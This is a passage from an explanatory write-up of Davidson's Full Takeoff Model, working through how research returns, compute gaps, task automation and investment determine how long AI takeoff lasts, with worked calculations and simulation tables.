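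But it takes more than a decade to get close to that speed, because progress depends on all the research done so far. If annual spending has been growing at 5% for a long time, the cumulative total equals 20 years of spending at the current level, so a few years of faster growth change it little. The total grows at 5% a year when spending accelerates, at about 8% five years later, and at more than 10% only after about eight years. Over those eight years, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar rises from 26% to about 55%.

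Davidson thought this forecast was a little slow. Hardware companies might double their research budgets almost at once and then continue growing them at 17%, which would immediately raise the growth of cumulative research spending from 5% to 10%. The model leaves out this jump. But he also doubted that the field could use so much new money well.

### The penalty for parallel research

Doubling the number of researchers in a given year usually less than doubles that year's progress, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results before they can start. Economists call this the *stepping-on-toes effect*. The Full Takeoff Model represents it by raising each year's research input to a power λ (lambda) below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input increases effective research by only 41%.

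A stronger penalty doesn't slow progress in every case, because the estimate of returns has to rise with it. The historical rate of chip improvement already reflects any penalty, so if the penalty is severe, each unit of effective research must have been worth more. The historical data determine the product of *r* and λ. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a later analysis by the research group Forethought, avoids the problem by using a single *r* that already includes the penalty.

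The penalty matters when spending increases suddenly. With λ at 0.5 and *r* doubled to fit the same historical data, FLOP per dollar grows at about 40% a year eight years after wake-up, compared with 55% without the penalty. Davidson ranks the penalty third among the inputs that most affect takeoff length.

### Software

Davidson had less evidence for software. *AI and Efficiency*, an OpenAI analysis, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. Over the same period, research input in computer vision grew at about 20% a year, according to an estimate by the economist Tamay Besiroglu based on the number of authors on papers, adjusted for salaries. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives returns of about 2.5.

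Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers working on a popular image benchmark get quick feedback and would be less efficient at reducing the computation needed for something nobody has done before. But Davidson also notes that some new algorithms seem to save more computation in large runs than in small ones. If so, progress towards full automation could be faster than progress on a small benchmark, which is a reason not to halve the estimate. When he drew values at random, he let the returns to software research range from 0.8 to 5.

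He guessed that spending on software research would grow at 25% a year after wake-up. That is faster than his guess for hardware research, because software spending starts from a smaller base and was already growing at 20% or more. Multiplying 25% by 1.25 gives 31%, so software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. The delay is short because spending was already growing almost that fast before wake-up.

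### Eight years for 4 OOMs, and under three for 2

These are the rates at the moment of wake-up:

| Factor | Continuous growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computation | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share used in the largest run | 75%, until it reaches its cap | 0.33 |
| FLOP per dollar | 26%, rising later | 0.11 |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |
| Total | 154% | 0.67 |

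Davidson rounds the total to 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share reaches its cap, it stops adding its 75% a year. FLOP per dollar grows about 40% a year on average over the first eight years, so the growth rates of the three remaining factors add up to an average of 93% a year, or 0.4 OOMs.

If the share can grow by one OOM, the other factors have to contribute the remaining 3 OOMs of a 4-OOM gap. At 0.4 OOMs a year, that takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds up to 8. The share reaches its cap well before then whether it grows at 75% or 110%, so both rates give the same result.

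In a gap of 2 OOMs, the same tenfold increase in the share covers half the distance. Training runs then grow at the faster rate of 0.7 OOMs a year almost all the way across, and the crossing takes just under three years (Davidson says two to three). Halving the gap has cut the time by about 60%. Doing the sum year by year, with the delay in hardware progress included, gives the following results for other gaps:

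| Compute gap | Years to cross | Average OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 OOMs | 11.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 OOMs | 15.3 | 0.5 |

The average speed stops falling after 4 OOMs because the extra spending on hardware research has had time to take effect.

The result also depends on how much room the share has left to grow. With 2 OOMs of room, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes 5.6 years. Davidson describes an extreme case in which one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and does a training run 100 times larger than any before it, which alone would cross a 2-OOM gap. Developers who scale up their training runs early therefore make a sudden jump later less likely, because they use up the room. Davidson doesn't conclude that developers should scale up early, since larger runs today might also bring wake-up forward and leave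 less time to prepare.

Cotra's projections in Bio Anchors are slower. She projected that effective compute would grow by 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later. Closing a 4-OOM gap at those rates would take 11 to 15 years. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that effective compute grew by about 1 OOM a year over the previous decade, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. At that pace, the gap would close in 4 years.

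Davidson's toy calculation has training runs growing more slowly after the world wakes up to AI than they did before. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable, because spending on one run can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Most of the rest comes from his assumption that software improves by 0.13 OOMs a year, a third of its rate in the decade before. That assumption is much easier to dispute. If he had kept returns at 2.5 instead of halving them, closing the gap would take 5.7 years.

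The Full Takeoff Model treats investment in more detail, which raises the estimate to about 12 years. For example, it accounts for the time manufacturers may need to upgrade their factories or build new ones before they can produce a better chip, and for the time the world's stock of chips takes to catch up when production speeds up. Both the 8-year and 12-year estimates leave out the research that AI would do while the gap closes. Including that research more than halves the 12-year estimate.

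## How does automating some tasks speed up the rest?

When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it can work on something else, and AI can do far more of that task than they did. Both effects raise output, but the tasks that AI can't do yet limit how far it rises. Davidson models this limit the same way for producing goods and for research into chips and algorithms, so one small example explains most of how both work.

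### A hundred workers and ten tasks

Suppose 100 people do all the work in an economy, split evenly across ten equally important tasks. Then AI becomes able to do five of the tasks, and the 50 people who did them move to the other five, which now have 20 people each. Everyone can leave the automated tasks only if AI matches the work of 20 people at each one, because otherwise some people would earn more by going back to help. Every task then gets the work of 20 people instead of ten, so output doubles.

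If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the same number of people concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, so:

minimum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI can do more than match people, since developers can run more copies. To find out what the extra copies add, we need a rule for combining the tasks, which is the CES function:

output = (average over all tasks of input^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here "input" is the amount of work done on a task, measured in workers. Davidson's best guess for ρ (rho) is −0.5, and raising a number to the power −0.5 means dividing 1 by its square root. The formula gives an output of 10 with 10 workers on every task, and 20 with 20.

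If AI now does the work of billions of people at each of its five tasks, those tasks add almost nothing to the average, because one divided by the square root of a huge number is almost zero. The five human tasks contribute 0.5 × 20^(−0.5), or about 0.112, and raising that to the power −2 gives an output of 80, eight times the original level. More AI can't raise output further, because 20 people are still doing each of the other five tasks.

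The general case follows the same steps. If each task starts with an input of 1, people end up putting 1/(1 − x) into each of the tasks they keep. With unlimited AI, only those tasks count towards the average:

output = ((1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This simplifies to:

maximum gain = (1 ÷ (1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.5, the power is 1 + 2 = 3, so the maximum gain is the cube of the minimum.

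| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The number of AI copies running determines where the economy ends up within the range. In the example with ten tasks, output is 4.6 times its original level if AI does the work of 200 people at each of its tasks, and 6.6 times if it does the work of 2,000. Davidson expects many copies to work on research after wake-up, because companies will pay a lot to speed up hardware and software progress.

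These gains raise the level of output, but the economy's growth rate depends on how quickly automation happens. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold, but that the effect looks very different over 300 years than over ten. A tenfold rise is growth of less than 1% a year over 300 years and about 26% a year over ten. Davidson uses this difference in pace to explain why growth never exploded, even though machines have already taken over more than 70% of the work people did in 1700.

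### What ρ does

The value of ρ determines how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If ρ were 1, the tasks would be perfect substitutes, and enough email could make up for having no plumbing. At 0, each doubling of AI's work would raise output by the same percentage, with no ceiling. Below 0, output has a ceiling, which drops as ρ becomes more negative. With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI, output would rise 64-fold if ρ were −0.2, 8-fold at −0.5, 4-fold at −1 and 2.8-fold at −2. If ρ were infinitely negative, tasks would be like ingredients in a fixed recipe, and extra AI would add nothing to the minimum twofold gain.

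A negative ρ also means that a task accounts for a smaller share of the value of output as more of it gets done relative to other tasks. Suppose AI does 100 times as much work at each of its five tasks as people do at each of theirs. The automated tasks then fall from half the value of output to about 9%. Economists see the same pattern in agriculture, whose share of the economy has shrunk as it has become more productive, while the shares of health care and education have grown.

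ρ also has to make up for the model's fixed list of tasks. If people will invent important jobs that AI can't do, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests choosing a lower ρ, which makes the unautomated tasks matter more. If AI will instead find new uses for work it can already do, ρ should be higher. Davidson based his best guess on evidence he considered only weakly relevant, so nobody should treat −0.5 as a measurement.

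Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the same basic structure, a CES function that combines complementary tasks, each of which either capital or labour can do. In their preliminary study of past American growth, capital's productivity at individual tasks rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. They conclude that automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. In Davidson's terms, much of the gain comes after AI has matched people at a task, as AI does more and more of that task.

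### Three production functions and what holds them back

In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research all take the same kinds of input: capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is how much output a given set of inputs produces.

Capital, meaning equipment such as machine tools and laboratory instruments, does a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts this share at about half for goods and services and 30% for hardware research, based on capital's share of costs. The model has no separate category for physical labour, so everything that capital doesn't do counts as cognitive work.

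A fixed stock of capital limits output even after full automation. Davidson makes what he calls wild guesses that if AI did all cognitive work, with unlimited copies but no added capital, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. It makes sense for the limit on research to be higher, since a million brilliant engineers could get much more out of an existing laboratory by choosing better experiments, while no amount of architectural talent could build a house without bricks.

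The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the ceiling on output at about four times its starting level. That ceiling depends on how well cognitive work can substitute for capital (ρ). If capital has half the weight and everything else is unlimited, the CES formula gives a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 6 when ρ is about −0.39.

The gains in the table above leave out capital, so they overstate how much automation would raise economic output. Automating half the cognitive tasks raises cognitive output 2 to 8 times, but with a fixed amount of capital and a sixfold ceiling, total output rises only 1.4 to 2.3 times. The same calculation for hardware research, with a hundredfold ceiling and no penalty for parallel work, gives an increase of 1.6 to 3.8 times.

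In the simulation, automation raises output, and the richer economy invests more in machines, so capital grows. Then cognitive work becomes so plentiful that adding more hardly matters, and capital grows at a fairly steady rate until better technology speeds it up again. By the report's own account, this last stage takes unrealistically long. Total factor productivity follows a preset path in the model, whereas billions of AGIs could presumably design factories that build more factories.

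Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy eventually automates all the work that is essential for continued growth. Output then becomes linear in compute and labour, so more computing power keeps raising it. Davidson's toy example also has no ceiling after full automation, because it leaves out capital. The ceiling in the full model therefore depends on the assumption that AI cannot do some physical tasks at any point during takeoff.

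In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of capital. Researchers test algorithms by training models with them, which requires chips. The simulation measures this input in physical FLOP instead of effective compute, so better algorithms don't increase it. Unlimited AI researchers would therefore run short of compute for experiments. How much this would slow them down is an empirical question, since the function alone doesn't determine it.

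There is no fourth function for research in other fields, such as medicine or materials. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that automating this research would matter less at first than automating production. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output right away, while doubling the inputs to research only makes technology improve faster, so the benefits take years to build up.

### One step of the simulation

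The simulation moves forward in short steps. Each one uses the stocks of chips, capital and knowledge left by the step before:

1. **The largest training run.** The model multiplies the computing power of the world's chips by the share that goes to the largest run, then by the efficiency of the algorithms. This gives the run's effective compute.
2. **The tasks AI can do.** It looks up this number on the curve that links training compute to tasks. AI takes over a task if the run was large enough and there are enough chips to replace the people doing it.
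3. **Who works on what.** It divides people, capital and effective compute between goods and services, hardware research and software research. Within each of these, people spread out evenly over the tasks that AI hasn't taken.
4. **Production.** The three functions give the output of the economy and the amount of research done in hardware and software.
5. **Better hardware and software.** The new research adds to the cumulative totals, and the returns to research determine how much FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency improve.
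6. **More capital and chips.** Part of the economy's output goes into capital and part into chips, which join those already in use. The larger stock and better algorithms then make the next training run bigger.

Human investment keeps growing throughout, and the model multiplies the effect of that growth by the effect of automation. If companies double the people and equipment they put into hardware research, and AI doubles what those people achieve, research input quadruples.

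Software progress takes effect sooner than hardware progress. A better algorithm works on every chip already in use, but a better chip design has no effect until the new chips are made, and at first they are only a small part of the stock. Both kinds of progress make the next training run larger, so AI can do more tasks, and allow more copies of the AI to work on the tasks it can already do.

Faster economic growth also increases spending on the largest training run. If automation raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, that spending grows 4 percentage points faster. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes this as conservative. The assumption is that AI raises chip production by no more than it raises the rest of the economy, although companies would have good reason to use AI to build chip factories first.

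### Research goes first

In the model, AI needs slightly less training to take over research tasks than tasks in the wider economy. When AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already have automated 40% of tasks in hardware and software research. Davidson ranks the size of this head start fifth among the assumptions that matter most for takeoff length, just ahead of the value of ρ for research.

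One reason for the assumption is that researchers don't deal with the public. A bank that wants to replace its advisers has to satisfy regulators and customers who distrust AI. A company that uses AI to write its own training code faces much less resistance, and its staff already know the work being automated. This matters because "readily" requires that organisations can make the necessary changes within a year.

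If some research tasks are already automated when takeoff begins, research starts out faster. Leaving aside capital and experiments, automating 20% of research tasks multiplies research output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 40% multiplies it by 1.7 to 4.6.

### Why there are usually enough chips to run the AI

A shortage of chips rarely delays automation, because the chips used to train an AI can run many copies of it afterwards. This holds even in a case from the *Takeoff speeds report* in which AGI takes only 10³² FLOP to train, well below Davidson's median requirement. If the training run lasts four months, the chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a second. A tenth of them could then run 100 million AGIs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second each. By the report's rough guess, about 20,000 people were doing high-quality software research at the time, so there would be enough chips to run AI replacements for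 all of them.

AI workers should also get more done than the people they replace. Under the model's assumptions, an AGI does 60 times as much research as a person, because thinking faster multiplies its output by 10, not sleeping or taking time off by 3, and greater motivation by 2. It is assumed to produce only 6 times as many goods and services as a person, since faster thinking is less useful for that work.

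If the full-automation requirement is low, the number of copies becomes a constraint. At 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the training chips could run only 10,000 AGIs, fewer than the number of human researchers. Davidson says that below 10²⁸ FLOP there may not be enough copies to speed up research much. Automating the whole economy takes many more copies. Even with a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, all the training chips would run about 10 million, far too few to replace the world's workforce.

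### Why the last stretch goes fastest

Across Davidson's scenarios, AI automation makes the world cross the compute gap about 2.5 times as fast on average, but the benefit isn't spread evenly. The reason is easier to see in a simple model, where Davidson treats the gap as a line from 1 to 0 that takes one second to cross at constant speed without automation.

Suppose that the distance left, d, is also the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. We can then multiply the speed by the gains from the example with ten tasks, which range from 1/d to 1/d³. With the minimum gain, the traveller sets off at a speed of 1, reaches 2 halfway along and 10 with a tenth of the distance left:

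time with minimum gain = ∫₀¹ d dd = 1/2 second

time with maximum gain = ∫₀¹ d³ dd = 1/4 second

So automation makes the journey 2 to 4 times as fast, and the 2.5 from the simulations is within that range. Davidson found the simulations strikingly similar to his toy model. The match is partly luck, because AI can already do a fifth of the tasks when takeoff begins, and starting the journey at 0.8 instead of 1 changes the range to between 2.5 and 7.8.

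The traveller spends three-quarters of the time on the first half of the line if the gain is at its minimum, and 94% if it's at its maximum. Most of takeoff therefore passes while people still do a large share of the work. The help that weaker AI gives to research strongly affects how long takeoff lasts. The last few tasks take little time unless they need far more training than the rest.

In the simulation, doubling the amount of research doubles the speed of progress at first, but some of that gain fades because the easier ideas run out sooner. On the other hand, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI take over more tasks than the last, so the share of work left to people shrinks faster as the gap closes.

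To find when AI becomes a bigger source of growth than rising human investment, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses the simpler case in which ρ is 0. If AI does a share f of software research, and people do the rest, then:

research input = people^(1 − f) × effective compute^f

If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI has automated a fraction f of research tasks, compute adds f × 100% to the annual growth of research input. Once f passes a quarter, this exceeds the growth in human investment, which Davidson guesses is 25%. The threshold for hardware research is also about a quarter. The threshold for spending on chips is higher, at around 45%, because that spending depends on growth in the whole economy, where AI can't replace capital. A negative ρ raises all these thresholds, and Davidson suggests about 35% is more realistic for software.

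A world that has only just reached the 20% mark would therefore still owe most of its progress to people and money. The acceleration becomes visible later. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values, and the median doubling times changed as follows in the years before full automation:

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
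|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Hardware and software speed up only modestly between ten and five years before the end, then about tenfold in the next four years. Davidson thinks the model's figures for world output grow too fast, because it leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

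Once AI can do all the research, software efficiency could double in weeks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The report assumes that a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AGI arrives. A hundred million AGIs would finish that in about two weeks, though the report rounds this up to a month and warns that a shortage of experiments could slow them down.

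The returns to software research, r, determine whether each doubling then comes faster than the last. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the total amount of research ever done. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled during that year, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 AGIs, which finish the second doubling in less than a year. Progress keeps accelerating without new chips as long as r stays above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows unless the supply of chips grows.

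Davidson's best guess for software is 1.25, which is only just above the threshold of 1 and doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for experiments. The corresponding figure for hardware is the returns to research (5.2) multiplied by the share of tasks that capital doesn't do (0.7). The result, 3.6, is well above 1, but each hardware improvement has to wait for factories to make the new chips.

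## How long is takeoff under each of the three settings?

In the Full Takeoff Model's simulations, takeoff lasts about five months under the aggressive setting, five years under the best-guess setting and 27 years under the conservative setting. All three runs assume that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP. Takeoff times differ because the settings vary in how far below that requirement the 20% mark lies, how fast people invest, and how much progress each unit of research produces.

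### The values behind the settings

Davidson doesn't print the aggressive and conservative values in his long summary, which links to a separate list. But he does discuss which values he finds plausible for most of the important inputs:

| Input | Fast end | Best guess | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Compute gap | 1 OOM | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
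| Returns to software research | 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Returns to hardware research | 7.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Yearly growth of world spending on AI computation | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| Yearly growth of the largest run's share | 450% | 75% | 55% |
| Yearly growth of hardware research spending | 35% | 17% | 8% |

The ends of the range for software returns are the limits he used when drawing values at random, so they should match the settings exactly. His slides label a gap of 1 OOM aggressive and a gap of 8 OOMs conservative. The ranges for investment and hardware returns may differ somewhat from the settings. The ends of the investment range are rates that he found barely conceivable or would be surprised to see exceeded, and those of the hardware range are estimates from different historical periods.

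The long summary gives best guesses, but no low or high values, for the growth of software research spending, the point of wake-up and ρ. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the penalty for parallel research, λ, at roughly two-thirds. At that value, 1,000 researchers working in parallel achieve only as much as 100 would without the penalty. One researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast avoids the penalty and achieves ten times as much as the 1,000 do together. The model's assumption that faster thinking makes AI researchers ten times as productive comes from this calculation.

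### Five simulated cases

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives simulated takeoff lengths for five cases, with and without the help of AI automation:

| Requirement | Setting | With AI automation | Without it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 times |
| Medium | Best-guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8 times |
| Medium | Conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7 times |
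| Short | Best-guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5 times |
| Long | Best-guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1 times |

"Short", "medium" and "long" refer to how soon full automation arrives, which depends mainly on how much compute it requires. The medium case requires 10³⁶ FLOP, as in the standard case. The short case requires less and the long case more, but neither the appendix nor the long summary gives the figures.

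Much of the spread between settings exists even without AI automating research. Without that automation, the conservative takeoff is 52 times as long as the aggressive one. If the settings use gaps of 8 OOMs and 1 OOM, the difference in gap size accounts for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from growth in effective compute, which is 1.1 OOMs a year in the aggressive run and 0.17 in the conservative one. Adding AI automation widens the ratio from 52 to 68, since AI helps more when research responds well to extra effort.

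Anyone arguing for a takeoff of a few months or a few decades therefore has to defend claims about both the gap and human investment. A strong or weak effect of AI on research would not by itself produce a takeoff that short or that long. In the aggressive setting, takeoff would last less than a year even if nobody used AI for research.

Davidson's long summary gives the best-guess takeoff without automation as about 12 years, but the appendix gives 14.0. The summary may use the figure for research tasks, which is 12.5 years in the appendix. The difference isn't important for the conclusion, because AI automation shortens takeoff by a factor of 2.4 if the baseline is 12 years and 2.8 if it is 14.0.

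Without automation, takeoff is longer in the short case (16.5 years) than in the medium case (14.0 years), even though the short case has the lower requirement. The likely reason is a shortage of chips for running AI, which can delay full automation when the requirement is low.

According to a comment under *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, training AGI at the model's default values takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running one copy for a working year. If the training requirement were 10³³ FLOP and running a copy took as much computation as it does at the default values, the computation used for training could run 10 billion copies for a year. That is plenty, so the requirement in the short case is probably well below 10³³ FLOP.

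The figures for research tasks support this explanation. Far fewer people work in hardware and software research than in the whole economy, so replacing them takes far fewer AI copies. In the short case without automation, AI goes from 20% to 100% of research tasks in only 8.8 years. With automation, the shortage hardly matters, because AI improves chips and algorithms fast enough to supply the missing copies.

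### Where AI automation helps most

Davidson says that AI automation makes the world cross the compute gap about 2.5 times as fast. None of the five cases above gives exactly that number, and their average is 3.1. The appendix also measures the time from 20% to 100% of research tasks:

| Requirement | Setting | With AI automation | Without it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Aggressive | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 times |
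| Medium | Best-guess | 5.5 years | 12.5 years | 2.3 times |
| Medium | Conservative | 32.3 years | 49.4 years | 1.5 times |
| Short | Best-guess | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 2.0 times |
| Long | Best-guess | 18.0 years | 56.8 years | 3.2 times |

These average 2.1, and all ten speed-ups together average 2.6. The 2.5 is a fair summary of the whole set, but the individual speed-ups range from 1.5 to 4.5.

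With automation, takeoff is longer for research tasks than for the economy in every case. Research tasks are easier to automate in the model, so AI reaches 20% of them earlier, and takeoff is measured from that point, when AI still contributes little to progress.

The speed-up is modest in the aggressive setting because there is so little time for research to pay off. A narrow gap can be crossed mostly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run, and AI research doesn't make that purchase go any faster. (The published lengths are also rounded, so the true speed-up for the economy could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.7.)

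In the conservative setting, AI has plenty of time to help, but the assumptions limit how much it can do. With software returns of 0.8, doubling all the research ever done raises software efficiency by only 74%. The setting also uses the slow values for the parallel penalty and for how much unautomated tasks hold back research. AI still saves 19.5 years, far more than in any other medium case, but this is a smaller share of the total.

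Automation matters most in the long case, because growth in human investment slows once it reaches a cap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on hardware research rises 17% a year until it reaches 3% of world output, which takes about 20 years. The cap is 1% in the long summary, which would take about 15 years to reach. After that, research spending can't grow faster than the economy. Most of a 63.6-year takeoff would fall in this slower period, unless AI increased the amount of research without a larger budget.

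### From 16 years to 27

In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson doesn't report the simulated settings and simply divides a gap by a speed:

| Row in the slides | Gap | OOMs per year | Length | Simulated setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 | about 3 years | 5.0 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 | 16 years | 27.0 years |

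The middle row has a narrower gap and a faster crossing than the best-guess setting, which covers 4 OOMs in 5 years, or 0.8 OOMs a year. Of the 1.3 OOMs a year in the slides, 0.3 come from higher spending, 0.2 from cheaper computation and 0.8 from better algorithms. That rate of algorithmic improvement is twice the previous decade's and six times what Davidson expects from human researchers alone after wake-up. The slides therefore assume that AI will do most of the work of improving algorithms.

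The conservative row combines a very wide gap with an ordinary speed. With human investment alone, Davidson's best-guess growth rates also crossed 8 OOMs at about 0.5 OOMs a year, taking 15.3 years. The conservative setting both widens the gap and lowers those growth rates.

We can estimate the effect with the slow ends from the table of inputs. Spending on chips then adds 10% a year. Hardware research grows at 8%, and with returns of 4.3 it raises FLOP per dollar by about 28% a year, averaged over three decades. If software research keeps growing at 20%, as it did before wake-up, returns of 0.8 turn that into 16%. The total is 54% a year, or 0.23 OOMs. If one OOM comes from giving the largest run a bigger share of the chips, the other 7 take about 30 years:

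7 OOMs ÷ 0.23 OOMs per year ≈ 30 years

The simulation is slower still, at 46.5 years without automation. It includes delays in manufacturing new chips, and it lowers the returns to research as technology approaches its limits. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, hardware starts 6 OOMs from its physical limit with returns of 2, and the returns fall to 1 by the time it has improved by 3 OOMs. Falling returns affect a long takeoff more than a short one, because a long takeoff uses up more of the remaining improvements.

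AI automation then cuts the 46.5 years to 27. The simulated takeoff is longer than the one in the slides because human investment is so slow in the conservative setting that AI automation doesn't make up for it.

It's hard to get a much longer takeoff from the model without raising the compute requirement. A gap of 8 OOMs is already slightly too wide for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. Davidson also argues that it's difficult to believe all at once that AI will have huge economic effects well before full automation, that full automation doesn't require an extreme amount of compute, and that decades will pass between those effects and full automation. Huge effects would attract investment and speed up research, which would close the gap within about ten years unless the requirement were extreme. The conservative setting is an exception only because of its assumption that chip production and research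 respond weakly even when trillions of dollars are at stake.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which assumptions have the most influence, Epoch AI moved one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. From the results, Davidson ranked the seven most important for takeoff length:

1. **The full-automation requirement.** A low requirement leaves more room to increase the largest run's share of the world's chips during takeoff. A high one means that spending and returns may have run into their limits by the time takeoff begins.
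2. **The compute gap.** A wider gap is a longer distance to cross.
3. **The penalty for parallel research.** Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research effort by eight. Progress becomes eight times as fast if there is no penalty, four times if λ is two-thirds, and 2.8 times if λ is one-half.
4. **The returns to software research.** If cumulative research grows at 25% a year, returns of 0.8 raise software efficiency by 20% a year and returns of 5 raise it by 125%. By the simple calculation without automation, a 4-OOM gap then takes 8.4 years at the low end and just under 4 at the high end.
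5. **The head start of research tasks.** This is how much easier they are to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. **How much unautomated research tasks hold back the rest.** This is the value of ρ for research.
7. **How far extra thinking time can replace training.** The further it can, the less training full automation needs.

The growth rates of investment don't appear in the list, even though investment drives progress before AI can do much research. A parameter's rank reflects both how strongly the model responds to it and how unsure Davidson is about its value. The range for software returns spans a factor of six, so they were likely to rank high. If better data narrowed that range, software returns would rank lower, although the model would respond just as strongly to a given change in them.

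Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial". The reviewer of Davidson's draft objected, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that the analysis shows only what happens when all the other parameters have their default values. If a parameter matters more or less when the others have different values, the ranking is misleading.

The share of chips in the largest run shows why the reviewer was right to worry. If that share can grow tenfold and only human investment is counted, takeoff with the default gap of 4 OOMs lasts 7.5 years whether the share grows at 55% or 450% a year. At either rate, the share reaches its maximum before takeoff ends. With a gap of 1 OOM, the faster growth cuts takeoff from 1.7 years to 0.4. Testing the growth rate only at a gap of 4 OOMs would therefore make it seem irrelevant, even though it could determine whether a narrow gap takes months or years to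 cross. Davidson attributes the model's takeoffs of under a year mostly to a narrow gap combined with a lot of room for the share to grow.

Similarly, lowering only the requirement understates how much shorter takeoff would be, because a low requirement goes with a narrow gap.

The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over many plausible values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of parameters. Another suggestion was to measure each parameter's correlation with takeoff length across the random simulations, where related inputs move together. Until someone does this, the ranking is most useful to readers who already accept values close to Davidson's best guesses.

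### Why a longer takeoff can end sooner

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, widening the compute gap makes takeoff longer but makes full automation happen earlier. The reviewer found this so counter-intuitive that they advised Davidson to point it out wherever he compared more and less aggressive scenarios.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute and full automation requires 10³⁶. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. From then on, AI helps with research, and growth is 2.5 times as fast, or 1.25 OOMs a year.

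| Compute gap | Compute for the 20% mark | Years until takeoff starts | Takeoff length | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 10³⁴ FLOP | 12 | 1.6 years | 13.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 10³² FLOP | 8 | 3.2 years | 11.2 |
| 6 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 4 | 4.8 years | 8.8 |

The total distance is 8 OOMs in every row. With a wider gap, AI becomes useful earlier, so the world covers more of that distance at the faster speed. Each additional OOM in the gap replaces 2 years of slow growth with 0.8 years of fast growth, so takeoff lasts 0.8 years longer but full automation arrives 1.2 years sooner.

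In the full model, a wider gap also makes wake-up happen earlier, because it reduces the compute needed for AI that can do 6% of tasks. Investment therefore starts to rise earlier, which adds to the effect.

If the aggressive setting has a gap of 1 OOM, its takeoff doesn't start until training runs reach 10³⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the compute needed to start takeoff in the best-guess setting. But the aggressive setting's fast investment growth and high returns to research speed up progress, so we can't tell from the gap alone which setting reaches full automation first.

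Davidson compares his model's dates with those from Bio Anchors for three requirements, each with a gap that he thinks suits it:

| Full-automation requirement | Compute gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

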